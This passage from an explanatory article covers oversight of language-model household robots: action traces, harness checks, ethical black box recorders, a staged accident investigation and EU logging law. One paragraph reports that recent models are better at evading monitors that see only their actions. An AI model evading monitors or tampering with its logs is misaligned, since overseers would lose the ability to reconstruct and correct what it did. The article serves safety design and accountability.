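| Why did the robot stop? | The log doesn't show that it stopped | A sensor detected an obstacle |
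| Was the mug already cracked? | Unknown | Only if a camera saw the crack |
| Was it the mug the user wanted? | Only if the log describes `mug_2` | Only if the trace includes images |

The trace also affects who should fix the problem. The model couldn't set the grip force or the braking, so the designer should change the skills. If the model had direct control, it might have chosen the speed itself, and the same trace would be evidence that it chose badly. The trace alone would not be enough, because it doesn't contain the user's request or the name of the running skill.

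### Limits on single actions

Limits on actions can prevent some of the damage that a record only helps people explain afterwards. The simplest limit is a list of permitted actions and objects. For example, the harness may let the robot pick up mugs but reject any call to pick up medicine. The harness can also require the user's confirmation before any action that the robot can't undo. Speed and force caps belong in the controller below the model, where they apply to skills, programs and primitive actions.

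Thea enforces some limits through fixed checks that run before a call and can't be skipped by the model. The main check is on movements of the robot's base. The model receives the distance to the nearest obstacle in four directions before it decides, and the harness measures these distances again just before the robot moves. The harness blocks navigation if there is no safe direction to start in, and shortens a direct movement that would go too far. On one of the robots, a single call to `move_base` can move the robot at most 80 centimetres or turn it at most 30 degrees. Thea also runs physical actions one at a time and stops after too many failures.

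These checks differ from Thea's written instructions, which the model may weigh against other considerations. A house rule such as "never touch the medicine" is only advice if it exists just as text in the prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore use the fixed checks for rules that must never depend on the model's compliance. But the model in Thea still decides whether to ask permission before touching personal belongings, and Wang and colleagues leave force limits and safety around people as open problems.

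A permission works only if the harness can detect the action it covers. If the user approves `tidy(kitchen)`, and the code inside that call throws away a cracked mug, a check on `discard` helps only if it also applies to calls made inside other calls. The harness should likewise check each call in a program as it runs. A trained policy makes no such calls, so the harness can't intercept a `discard`, though it can still keep the arm away from the bin and limit its speed and force.

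In the broken-mug case, a speed cap of 0.4 m/s while carrying objects would probably have been enough. With the same stopping time, holding the mug in place would have required 3.7 N, below the grip's 4.0 N limit. A cap on grip force is harder to set, since a force that is safe for a thin glass may be too weak for a heavy mug.

### Robot event recorders

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, called an ethical black box. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Its fields include the requested and actual position of each motor, sensor readings, images, sound, text commands from the user and the robot's replies. Another field holds a code for the robot's decision and, if available, a reason, such as "obstacle detected".

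Almost all of these fields are optional. None of them covers approvals or the alternatives open to the robot, but manufacturers can add their own fields. For a language-model agent, they would also have to add one for the saved model input.

Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. A household robot should follow the same rule, and its model should have no action that edits the log. The draft standard adds a checksum to each record, which can reveal accidental damage. The checksum function isn't designed for security, so someone who altered a record could calculate a matching checksum. A digital signature would protect better against tampering.

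The suggested recording intervals are too long to capture how the mug broke. The draft gives two seconds for movements and short-range sensors, and ten seconds for camera images, as possible defaults. In the trace above, everything that matters happens within half a second. But recording images more often takes a lot of storage, since even one image every ten seconds comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a day at the image size in the standard's example.

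When its storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that an aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is too short if a user comes home in the evening and finds a broken mug. One solution is to keep the skill calls for months and the detailed trace for a day, and to permanently save the part of the trace around a sudden stop, a lost object or a failed verdict. This still loses the detailed trace of damage that no sensor detected and the user discovers a week later.

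Storing traces for longer also means keeping more images of people in their homes. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), an early discussion of the ethical black box, listed the recorder's time window and the privacy of its data among the questions for further research. A designer can reduce the privacy risk by storing the trace on the robot and letting the user decide who may open it.

### Testing investigators and monitors

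In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tested a recorder by staging an accident. A volunteer played a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps the arms lift loads. In the story, the worker scuffled with a supervisor, who fell. Later the exoskeleton lost power and a box hit the worker in the face. Two investigators who didn't know the story interviewed the participants and studied the recorder's data, which contained 12 readings per second.

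The investigators identified the power failure with high confidence, because every reading had dropped to zero. They couldn't establish whether the worker had pushed the supervisor. The data showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but a fault had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log.

The recorded zeros were evidence of a power failure, but a faulty recorder could also have written them. After the exercise, the team proposed a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was switched on and working. The investigators also found the raw data hard to interpret and asked for a way to plot or replay it. HoloAgent-0, the framework by Zhou and colleagues, has similar tools that let its developers record messages between the robot's software components and visualise its runs.

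The investigators thought they should have studied the data before the interviews so they could ask better questions. They also warned that a persuasive log can still mislead, because it covers only part of what happened. The exercise used one staged scenario and no language model, so it can't show how often investigators would reach the right conclusion about a household robot.

Du and colleagues' AI judge did assess a language-model agent, but it only had to decide whether each action had achieved its stated goal, not what had caused a failure or who was responsible. Outside robotics, the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models are better at evading monitors that are given only their actions. This is another reason to give a robot's monitor the model's input, its reasoning and the sensor trace as well as the list of calls.

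A designer could measure how much the trace helps by staging breakages with known causes, such as a weak grip, a sudden stop and a push from the second robot. Some investigators would receive only the skill calls, and others would also receive the trace. The test could include AI monitors. The designer should count confident wrong answers separately from cases where the investigator says the evidence is insufficient.

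### Logging duties in European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety rules for machinery, including many robots. It requires a log of interventions and new versions of safety software, which must stay available for five years after each upload. A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must also record data on the decisions of its safety software and keep that data available for one year. Both logs are meant to show the authorities, on request, that the machine meets the rules. The regulation generally applies from 20 January 2027, under a correction made in 2023.

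These rules may not apply to the household robot. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use, except electrically operated furniture, if the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes broader logging duties. High-risk AI systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the companies that provide or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

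According to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with safety at work, the same amendment means that the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules. The legal commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that these requirements include the logging duties and should apply by 2 August 2028.

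Even then, the duties may not cover the decision an auditor most wants to understand. The amendment narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. That probably includes software that stops the robot before it hits someone, but not a model that chooses which mug to fetch. The designer would need to keep records of both to explain the broken mug.
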